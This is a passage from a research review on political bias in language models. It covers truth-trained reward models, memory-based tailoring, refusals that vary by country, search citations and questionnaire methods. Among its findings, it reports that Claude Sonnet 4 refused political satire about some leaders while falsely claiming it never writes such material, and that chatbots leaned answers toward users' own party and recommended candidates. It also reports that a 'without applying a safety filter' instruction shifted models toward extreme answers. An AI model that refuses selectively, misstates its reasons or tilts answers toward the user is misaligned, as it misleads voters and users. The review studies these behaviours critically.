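Preference data usually rewards several qualities at once, such as being helpful, harmless and truthful. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness to see whether it contributes to a model's political lean. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement called for more regulation of business to protect consumers, and the right-leaning statement called for less regulation to promote growth. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

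The team first tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not explain the difference.

The main experiment used base versions of Pythia in three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fulay and colleagues turned them into reward models using only true and false statements, with no human preference data. They used four datasets separately:

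- TruthfulQA, questions that tend to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, facts from Wikipedia
- SciQ, questions about science
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated

The team trained models of three sizes on four datasets, training each of the 12 combinations five times on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements received higher average scores. The lean usually grew with model size.

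The political content that the team found in the factual data cannot explain the result, because they removed it before training. They found it by searching for political keywords and checking the matches by hand. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets, and included 35 SciQ questions about climate change.

They also checked whether writing style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. The team trained a much simpler model using only the words and short phrases that occurred in true and false statements. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results bore no clear relation to theirs, so a simple difference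 in wording is an unlikely explanation, though such a model would miss subtler differences in tone.

The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues used a regression, which separates the effect of a statement's political side from the effects of its topic and the model scoring it. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements score higher. For the three existing reward models, the baseline effect of a statement's side is −0.516. The row for taxation reads +0.641, but this is an adjustment to the baseline, so the two have to be added:

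−0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125

On taxation, the right-leaning statements score slightly higher, but the difference is small compared with the standard errors of its two parts (0.139 and 0.182). It may be safer to say that these models' lean to the left disappears on taxation. The same sum for climate change gives −1.371, a strong lean to the left. The models trained on facts also favoured the right on taxation, by 0.031, and on the death penalty, by 0.151.

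Fulay and colleagues did not find the source of the lean or establish whether training for truth produces more of it than other training would. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit such leans from pretraining. On this account, training on facts teaches the model to score true-sounding statements highly, and associations from pretraining make left-leaning statements sound truer. That would fit the effect of size, since the value differences between Llama and Gemma models also grew as the models got larger. But Christian and colleagues did not test Pythia or political statements.

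Other researchers have found the size effect in finished assistants. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, to compare models' answers with the positions of German parties. The answers were closer to the positions of left-leaning parties, especially for larger models.

The evidence on whose opinions reward models favour is less consistent. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the groups in Santurkar and colleagues' survey data. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the opposite of the liberal graduates whom OpenAI's tuned models resembled. One of the seven, UltraRM, had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test.

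The two methods may measure different things. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two opposed statements scores higher. Elle converted scores into a spread of answers and compared it with the spread within each group. By that measure, a model with no strong preferences would best match a group whose members disagree. Either way, a reward model's scores do not reliably indicate the views of the people who rated its training data.

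### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from what developers are trying to achieve. The argument has four parts:

1. Post-training introduces the lean, and the training text does not.
2. Training for harmlessness favours the left, because it rewards avoiding harm and unfairness and leaves out values that conservatives also prize, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
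3. Training for honesty favours the left, because it rewards following the evidence, and parts of the right reject expert findings on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
4. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and treating this as a fault means opposing harmlessness and honesty.

The claim about post-training is the easiest to test, and it looks wrong at least for OLMo 3, whose base model already had a political lean. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a preference for harmless options was absent from the base model and appeared mainly during preference training. If the smaller OLMo 3 model that Ceron and colleagues studied developed in the same way, its political lean came before its preference for harmless options, so harmlessness training could have strengthened the lean but not started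 it.

The argument about harmlessness has some support. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models playing roles in political scenarios averaged 17.0 out of 20 for egalitarianism, 7.1 for attachment to tradition and 6.1 for deference to authority. These scores fit the pattern Hagendorff describes, but they don't show that harmlessness training produced it.

People on the left and the right both want to prevent harm, but they disagree about what counts as harm. An opponent of abortion believes it kills a person, and a supporter of gun rights may believe a gun ban leaves victims defenceless. Hagendorff also cites studies linking left-leaning governments to lower inequality, better health and less military conflict. These links are mostly correlations, and the list omits outcomes that conservatives might stress, such as economic growth.

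If rules about harm lean left, it is because companies chose to define harm that way, and they could define it differently. Such rules also do not cover many political questions. A ban on hateful language, for example, does not cover the top rate of income tax.

Hagendorff is right that an accurate model will sometimes contradict one party more than the other, and he cites Fulay and colleagues' experiment as evidence that truthfulness pushes models left. Their results by topic do not fit that claim well. In the models trained on facts, the leftward lean was more than three times as large on labour unions (−0.232) as on climate change (−0.066). Scientific consensus is strong on climate change, but evidence alone cannot settle whether unions deserve support. These models seem to have learned to treat some statements of value as true, which honesty does not require.

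*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions that research can answer, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. The models predicted 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals, all on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. They were right 70.3% of the time when the finding matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the free-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the first group, and the overall gap was still 9.5 points after the team matched the questions for difficulty.

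If models were only following the evidence, their accuracy should not depend so much on which side the evidence favours. However, guessing could explain part of the difference without political bias. The interventionist expectation was correct for 57.7% of the findings, and a model that picked the interventionist answer at that rate when unsure would be right more often on those findings than on the others.

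The direction of the mistakes is a better test. A model guessing in those proportions would make the same number of mistakes in each direction, about 24% of its guesses (0.577 × 0.423). The commercial models made more mistakes in the interventionist direction than in the free-market direction, but the difference was only 2.3% of all their mistakes. For the open models, it was 7.3%. So the models lean more interventionist than the evidence supports, but the commercial models do so only slightly.

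The same data are evidence that a left lean is not inevitable. On 42.3% of these questions, an honest model would give the answer that free-market supporters expect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on those questions than on the others. Hagendorff's argument is strongest as a warning that removing every left-leaning answer would also remove some accurate ones. It does not show that the whole lean comes from honesty, or that developers cannot reduce the part that doesn't.

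### Other proposed causes

Commentators have suggested four further causes, which could operate together.

| Proposed cause | How it would work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to experts | Training rewards answers that follow academic journals, public agencies and established news outlets, which sometimes support positions that Americans regard as liberal | Partly tested |
| International audience | Companies offer one model worldwide, and views that are moderate abroad, such as support for public health insurance, count as left-wing in the United States | Conjecture |
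| Staff politics | Employees who are more liberal than the American public write the rules and judge which answers sound neutral | Conjecture |
| Association with hateful text | Hateful posts online often appear alongside ordinary conservative views, so training against the first also discourages the second | Indirect evidence |

Deference to experts could explain a model's political lean on climate change, but not its larger lean on labour unions. Neither Fulay and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues varied how much a model relied on experts, so they tested this explanation only indirectly.

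The international explanation predicts that models will look centrist outside the United States. The Swedish study found this for five of six models, but Exler and colleagues found a left lean by German standards. The difference may come from the models or the methods, since the Swedish team used writing tasks and the German team used a questionnaire.

The experiment with politically sorted feedback showed that the politics of the people judging answers can change a model's politics, which makes it plausible that the politics of a developer's staff can too. But employees mostly write rules and examples rather than judge answers, and they have to follow company policies on neutrality. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under rules written by politically different teams.

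The idea about hateful text holds only if models link mainstream conservatism with extremism. Graham and colleagues found some sign of this link when they trained GPT-4.1 on dry answers favouring free markets. The model's score on 85 prompts about hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.28. When asked what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination.

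However, the same training raised the model's score for hard-left views from 0.11 to 0.31. It therefore seems more likely that the training loosened the model's restraint in general than that free-market economics has a special link to the far right. The experiment also reversed the proposed cause by adding conservative text instead of penalising hateful text. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to post-train two copies of a model, penalise hateful text in only one, and compare their answers on subjects such as taxes and gun laws.

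## How the user, the language and web search change the answer

Training gives a model political tendencies, but the same model can still give different answers. Its answer can change with details from the user's earlier conversations, a long exchange it tries to stay consistent with, or web pages it has just found. It can also change if the question is in Chinese instead of English, or about one country's president instead of another's. A test that sends one short question in English, with no history, therefore measures only one of many answers the model could give.

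### What the chatbot remembers about the user

ChatGPT's memory feature summarizes a user's past conversations and uses them to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Someone who once mentioned a job at an oil refinery might get different voting advice from someone who mentioned a job at a university.

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University measured this effect between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers their party and voting intentions, but the researchers did not share these with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to ask ChatGPT about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news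 and how to vote.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT rarely answers the same way twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

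memory effect = (average gap between an answer with memory and one without) − (average gap between two answers without memory)

Memory changed the political lean of the answers by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure doesn't indicate the direction of the change. When the researchers took each participant's party into account, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own side.

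By the same conversion, that average shift is a little over 0.08 points, on a scale whose ends are six points apart. Nobody could notice a change that small in a single answer. But the average would be the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the others didn't move.

Two of the project's examples show much larger changes. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote. The answer without memory was rated 0, while the answer with memory was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Shifting toward the user's side can therefore make an answer more balanced, as it did in the Ohio case.

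Only 2 of the 576 answers to the questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in the sources or tone of the answers, and they think the lean comes from what the answers emphasise.

They describe the analysis as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The evidence that memory changes the lean (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that the change favours the user's party (p < 0.05). With memory off, the model can often still see the user's full name and approximate location, so the measured effect may be only part of the total tailoring. A user who openly states a party, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's survey tests, gives the model a much stronger cue than most people's memory settings would.

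The Princeton figure covers one chatbot, in five American states, over four days, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general almost never recommend candidates. McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates to Americans (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok doing the same in Brazil before the 2026 elections, and that this breaks Brazilian electoral law.

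### Conversations that press for a stance

Many tests of political lean stop after the first answer. *PoliticsBench* tested eight models on 20 four-stage role-play scenarios, on subjects such as forming a union at work. In the first stage, the model is told about a dispute and asked for its thoughts and feelings. It is then asked to weigh conflicting loyalties in the second stage, to say what is non-negotiable under a deadline in the third, and to say what it sacrificed and why that was worth it in the fourth. Three judge models scored each answer's commitment from 0 (a refusal or no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with a commitment to act).

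The models' commitment scores averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 during the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 at the third stage. Their political direction hardly changed, shifting by an average of 0.61 points between the first stage and the last on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Grok shifted the most, moving 8.44 points to the right. A model that hedges when asked directly may therefore take a firm stance under pressure, but the pressure does not usually move it to the other side.

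The experiment doesn't show that a long conversation has this effect by itself, because the role-play also has the model play a character, face a deadline and answer prompts that all but require it to commit. An equally long conversation without that pressure would be a better comparison than the direct questions. In the later stages, the answers also became more sensitive to wording, so a single transcript of a chatbot taking a strong stance late in a conversation is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

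The scale's zero point is also unreliable, because the judges placed a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points to the left. Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, so they were closer to the balanced answer than their distance from zero suggests. This affects the estimated size of the models' lean much more than the finding that the lean stayed steady.

### Which government the question is about

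A model can treat the American left and right equally and still treat two governments differently. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for this difference in ten models from six companies. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

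The board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive group. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
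| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Chinese models, from DeepSeek, refused about as often as some American ones, so censorship rules that bind Chinese companies cannot fully explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it never writes such material about any political leader. The board warns against treating a model's stated reasons as the actual cause of a refusal.

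One possible defence of the refusals is that a flyer against the Thai king could put its author in prison. The flyer request began by saying that a protest was taking place in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume the user was there. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits a concern for safety. But this defence is weaker for limericks, which pose less risk to a protester, and the board sent all its requests from Australia, where these laws do not apply.

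Taiwan does not fit an explanation based on speech laws. It protects political speech, but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan's authorities and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Perhaps models learn to treat anything connected with a dispute over China as delicate, but the board did not look for causes. (Its breakdown for Taiwan gives conflicting rates for several other models, apparently because the names are attached to the wrong rows.)

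The refusals do not mean the models prefer authoritarian governments. The board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models refused these equally often for both groups, at 41%. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but often because of the danger to the protester.

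All the requests were in English. They went directly to the models rather than through the companies' apps, and the hosting services' extra safety filters were switched off. Someone using DeepSeek's own app or writing in Thai might get different results.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences in how models analyse conflicts between countries. They wrote 61 descriptions of possible violations of international law, such as war crimes, and swapped the names of the aggressor and the target. A model that applies the law evenly should give the same analysis both times. If it describes one country's attack as an invasion and the other's as a security operation, the difference must come from the countries' names or from chance.

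To estimate the part due to chance, the team included countries with no recent conflict between them, such as France and Germany, and invented countries such as Estrygon and Barataria. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair on five points: loaded language, the seriousness given to the harm, depth of argument, use of legal standards and assignment of responsibility. Each point scored from 0 to 3, so a pair could score up to 15. The team then calculated

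difference due to the countries = average score for rival countries − average score for control countries

All seven models scored higher on the rival countries than on the controls, over 5,600 pairs in total. The difference ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model. Without the controls, a reader could mistake ordinary inconsistency between two long answers for political bias. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 on rival countries, which implies a control score of 2.85, almost the same as the 2.87 that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored on rival countries.

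For some models, much of the difference came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The total score measures how unequally a model treated the countries, not which one benefited, so a high score for a Chinese model is not evidence that it favours China. Two Chinese models and one American model, GPT-OSS-20B, had the three highest scores on rival countries.

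### The language of the question

The same question can get a different answer in another language, as Waight and colleagues found for questions about China's leaders. In a 2026 comparison reviewed by Abboud and colleagues, Ko also found that some models answer differently depending on the language and sometimes come closer to official state positions.

If a company made its chatbot even-handed on English questions about Taiwan but left its Chinese answers unchanged, an English-only test would miss the difference.

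Web search may counteract this effect or add another. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai studied Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and found that it relied mostly on British and American English-language sources, whatever the language of the question (summarised in Yang, 2025, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*). A Taiwanese voter asking in Chinese could therefore get an answer based largely on foreign coverage of the election.

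### What the chatbot finds on the web

A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a search query, gets a list of pages, chooses some of them and writes an answer from them. Political bias can enter when the search engine ranks the pages and again when the model chooses among them. The answer may then be one-sided even if the model summarises every chosen page fairly.

A simple way to measure this is to average the political ratings of the sources in an answer, as *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) does:

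source lean = (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ) / n

where each l is the rating of one cited website, from −10 for the left to +10 for the right, and n is the number of citations. If an answer cites four sites rated −4, −3, −2 and +1, its source lean is −2. The model's own lean does not appear in the formula.

By these ratings, every AI search system in the study cited sources left of centre on average, but so did the traditional search engines. Yang also describes a study in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to an AI search tool and to Google News. The AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than Google News's. Much of the imbalance in AI citations may therefore come from the search results or the supply of news on the web, rather than from the language model.

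Yang's own study covers real users' questions instead of invented ones. It includes 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, collected between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Among these, left-leaning outlets were clearly over-represented for all three companies, and low-credibility outlets were rare.

Yang classed an outlet as left-leaning if the people who shared its links on Twitter were mostly registered Democrats, so even an article about a football match from such an outlet would count as a left-leaning citation. The finding is about which outlets supply the information, and it doesn't establish that the answers themselves leaned left.

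A case from the 2026 midterms gives more direct evidence that sources can affect an answer. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a network of sites that look like local newspapers. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo found that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

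The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a close House race. They belong to a network of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and NPR could not find out who runs them. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in about half of its answers to NPR (19), according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR asked about races that the network had targeted, so the share would be much lower for election questions in general.

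A model with no preference between the parties could have given the same answer. If one candidate's supporters have filled a site with detailed policy articles and the opponent's have not, a search for policy detail will favour the first candidate. This happens easily in local races, because few reporters cover them and there is little else to find. The researchers who studied the pro-Russian Pravda network gave a similar explanation for its appearance in chatbot answers. Developers can partly prevent the problem, since Huo reported that Google's products mostly avoided the sites that ChatGPT cited.

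Researchers have only recently begun to separate the model's effect on answers from the effect of the search results. *Polistemics* (2026) argues that earlier election audits did not do this, and tests models on parties' positions using information the researchers control. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) takes a similar approach to the midterms. It asks five questions and gives every model the same ten search results for each question. Most of the results are articles that real systems had cited, and one set includes an article that wrongly attributed views about 9/11 to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. When every model receives the same pages, differences in what they cite or repeat must come from the models.

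Broader audits cannot show whether a biased answer comes from the model or its sources. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% combines three different faults, it gives little indication of how often the answers favoured one side.

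A service can limit its assistant to a list of approved sources, but the assistant can then answer fewer questions. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines this trade-off. Choosing the list can also introduce a political lean. Companies are unlikely to detect a lean in the sources from user ratings. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between the outlets' political leaning and which answer users preferred.

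## Measuring politics with questionnaires and voting records

Most of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. In a forced-choice test, a researcher shows a model a list of political statements, allows only fixed answers such as "agree" and "disagree", and turns the answers into a score. These tests are easy to run and let researchers compare a model with voters or parties that have answered the same statements. But they differ from ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to reply with one word.

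### How the scoring works

The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Törnberg and Schimmel scored these as 2, 1, −1 and −2. They reversed the sign wherever agreement is the left-wing answer, so that a positive score always indicates a right-wing answer. The table applies their scoring to four of the test's economic statements, using invented answers.

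| Statement | Agreement counts as | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freer the market, the freer the people | Right | Disagree | −1 |
| The rich are too highly taxed | Right | Strongly disagree | −2 |
| Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public | Left | Strongly agree | −2 |
| Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold | Left | Agree | −1 |

The average is −6/4 = −1.5, well to the left on a scale from −2 to 2. Now suppose the researcher rewords the last statement as "Land should be a commodity to be bought and sold", so that agreement counts as right-wing. A model with a settled view would switch to "disagree" and keep its score. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would still answer "agree", and its average would become

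(−1 − 2 − 2 + 1) / 4 = −1

One statement has moved the result by half a point, an eighth of the whole scale.

On the full test, each statement matters less. The test's makers keep their scoring formula secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it from the results of 372 randomly completed questionnaires. Eighteen statements count towards the economic scale, 43 towards the social scale and one towards neither. Both scales run from −10 to 10. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, and the same change to a social answer moves it by 0.47. Rewording a single statement therefore cannot move a model's result far, but a new instruction or language affects every statement at once.

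The social scale is also lopsided, because agreement points the same way on 31 of its 43 statements. A model that gave the same extreme answer to every statement would land more than four points from the centre. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, landed near the centre, apparently because its answers were random and averaged out. About half of them pointed left, as expected by chance.

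### What the questionnaires found

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the Political Compass, SapplyValues (46 statements) and 8Values (70 statements), giving each model each questionnaire ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models landed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter. The exception was Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere. The table gives the average positions of six models, with negative numbers for left and libertarian.

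| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| Command R | −1.4 | 0.6 |

The three questionnaires ranked the models similarly on economics, with the Political Compass correlating at 0.92 with 8Values and 0.91 with SapplyValues. Models' social scores on the Political Compass, however, were almost unrelated to their scores on the SapplyValues authority scale (0.03) but correlated strongly with their scores on its cultural progressivism scale (0.72). Calling the models "libertarian" on the basis of their Political Compass social scores is therefore misleading, because they give progressive answers on matters such as sex and religion but don't necessarily favour a weaker state.

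Relying on one questionnaire can be misleading. On economics, Grok 4 scored slightly left of centre on the Political Compass and slightly right of centre on the other two questionnaires.

The Political Compass also has a doubtful zero point, since the test dates from 2001, as Debevc and colleagues point out. Voting-advice questionnaires avoid this problem by comparing answers with the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which voters used more than 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, asks for agreement, disagreement or neutrality on 38 statements. Researchers who give it to a model usually calculate

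agreement with a party = number of identical answers / 38

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a Danish team that used the same kind of questionnaire in February and March 2026. The team asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to respond to statements from the Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026, which help voters compare candidates. The responses placed all the models at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The Social Democrats have often led Danish governments, so responses left of the Danish centre can still be mainstream in Denmark.

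### Replacing quiz statements with real votes

Choosing different statements for a quiz could change its result. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used every motion that three parliaments had voted on in a given period: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. To keep out persuasive language, they removed the preambles and kept only the clauses that propose action. They then told each model to vote for or against each motion, with abstention as a third option in Spain, and compared its votes with those of the parties.

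In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with far-right ones, such as the Dutch Freedom Party (PVV), Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. Most of the models were small and all are now old (the best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini), so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of European parties, which political scientists have rated from 0 to 10 on economics and on culture. The team worked out how parties' votes relate to their ratings, and used this to convert the models' votes into ratings. The Dutch map fits poorly with the team's summary that the models are "liberal-progressive". On culture, the models score about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while progressive Dutch parties score about 1 to 2. Inconsistent voting may partly explain this, since it pulls a model towards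 the middle of the map.

Agreement rates have a different weakness. A model that voted for every motion would agree most with whichever party supports the most motions, whatever that party's politics.

The motions also allowed an experiment that an ordinary quiz does not. The team attributed the same motion to each party in turn and measured how much the model's support changed:

effect of a party's name = share of motions supported with the name − share supported without it

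Most models became less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. This is political bias by the standard of equal treatment, because only the motion's sponsor changed.

Language models' answers to a political questionnaire don't always match their positions on real referendums. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, Smartvote, and on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026. On Smartvote, 66 models clustered left of the Swiss parliament's average. Eight leading models compared on both tests agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a moderate party, on Smartvote, but agreed with The Centre 22 points more on the referendums. A model's Smartvote position did not predict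 which side it would favour in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Two of the eight models voted no on most of the 48 proposals. Grok rejected 45 and Mistral rejected 40. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those where it was conservative. This looks like a preference for the status quo, which a left–right score would miss or misrepresent.

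Memory may explain some of the difference between the models' left-wing questionnaire answers and their more moderate referendum votes. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. Barmettler's prompts included each vote's title and date, and the results were public, so the model may have recalled some of them from its training text. A model that repeats the winning side will look centrist if centre parties usually win. The change from four possible answers to two also affects the comparison. A cleaner test would use proposals that nobody has voted on yet.

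### Which findings survive rewording

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) brought doubts about the whole method to prominence. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models answered the Political Compass differently when allowed to write freely. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, and small changes of wording could alter them.

Later results suggest that a model's overall position is more stable. Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven models with ten wordings of the instruction that precedes each statement. On the Political Compass, differences between models accounted for about 95% to 97% of the variation in scores, and the wording of the instruction for less than 1%. However, this was a gentle test, because the wordings differed only in phrases such as "What is your opinion" and "State your opinion", and the statements stayed the same.

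How researchers read the answer can matter much more. In the same audit, Llama 3 8B scored −3.7 on the economic scale and −3.9 on the social scale when it wrote out its choices, but −1.0 and −1.3 when the team took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

The September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues varied far more at once. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer labels, option order and other features, and ran the whole Political Compass under each. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, enough to reorder models that score close together but too little to move a strongly left-leaning model to the right.

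An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much larger effect. When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, the instruction moved their social scores between 0.59 and 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. It also greatly increased their agreement with a statement about racial superiority. Such an instruction changes the task, so the shift doesn't show that ordinary paraphrases have an equally large effect.

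A model's habit of agreeing or disagreeing with statements could also create a false lean. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements on the Political Compass where agreement is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. A tendency to agree would therefore move a model's score to the right, which they argue makes the models' left-wing scores more convincing. But a tendency to disagree would move the score to the left, and the Swiss referendums suggest that some models have this tendency. Debevc and colleagues address the problem better by giving equal weight to social statements where agreement is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian. The economic statements were already balanced. In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, about 70% of the answers still pointed left or libertarian, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

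Results based on parliamentary votes are similarly robust to rewording. Chen and colleagues reworded the voting instructions for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". The smaller models changed some votes and the GPT models rarely did, but the overall pattern of agreement with parties stayed the same.

The size of a lean is less stable than its direction. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the Wahl-O-Mat to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek in German and English. In both languages, the models agreed least with the far-right AfD, and the centre-left Social Democrats and the Greens ranked at or near the top. But ChatGPT's agreement with the Greens rose from 58% of statements in English to 84% in German, and its agreement with the AfD rose from 11% to 26%. Models probably chose "neutral" less often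 in German, which would raise their agreement with every party that takes clear positions. Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the lean as largely independent of language, which is true of the order of the parties but not of the percentages.

Answers on single issues are the least reliable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputes, mostly outside the United States. Each question was asked directly, with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, in reversed form and, where applicable, in a local language. The model kept the same stance across all versions in 118 of the 216 pairs of model and dispute (55%).

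No method changed any model's view that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified, but some other stances were close to guesses. Eight of the nine models sided with India over Kashmir, but seven of them gave the opposite answer to at least one of three paraphrases of the direct question. Alali and colleagues set the models to vary their wording, so chance explains some of these reversals. A single answer about Kashmir is therefore weak evidence that a model favors either side.

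### Who the model thinks is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel measured how much the asker's identity shifts a model's answers. They took the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, added a sentence before each one identifying the asker, and checked whether each of the model's answers was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

| Asker | Questions on which six models were closer to Democrats |
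|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
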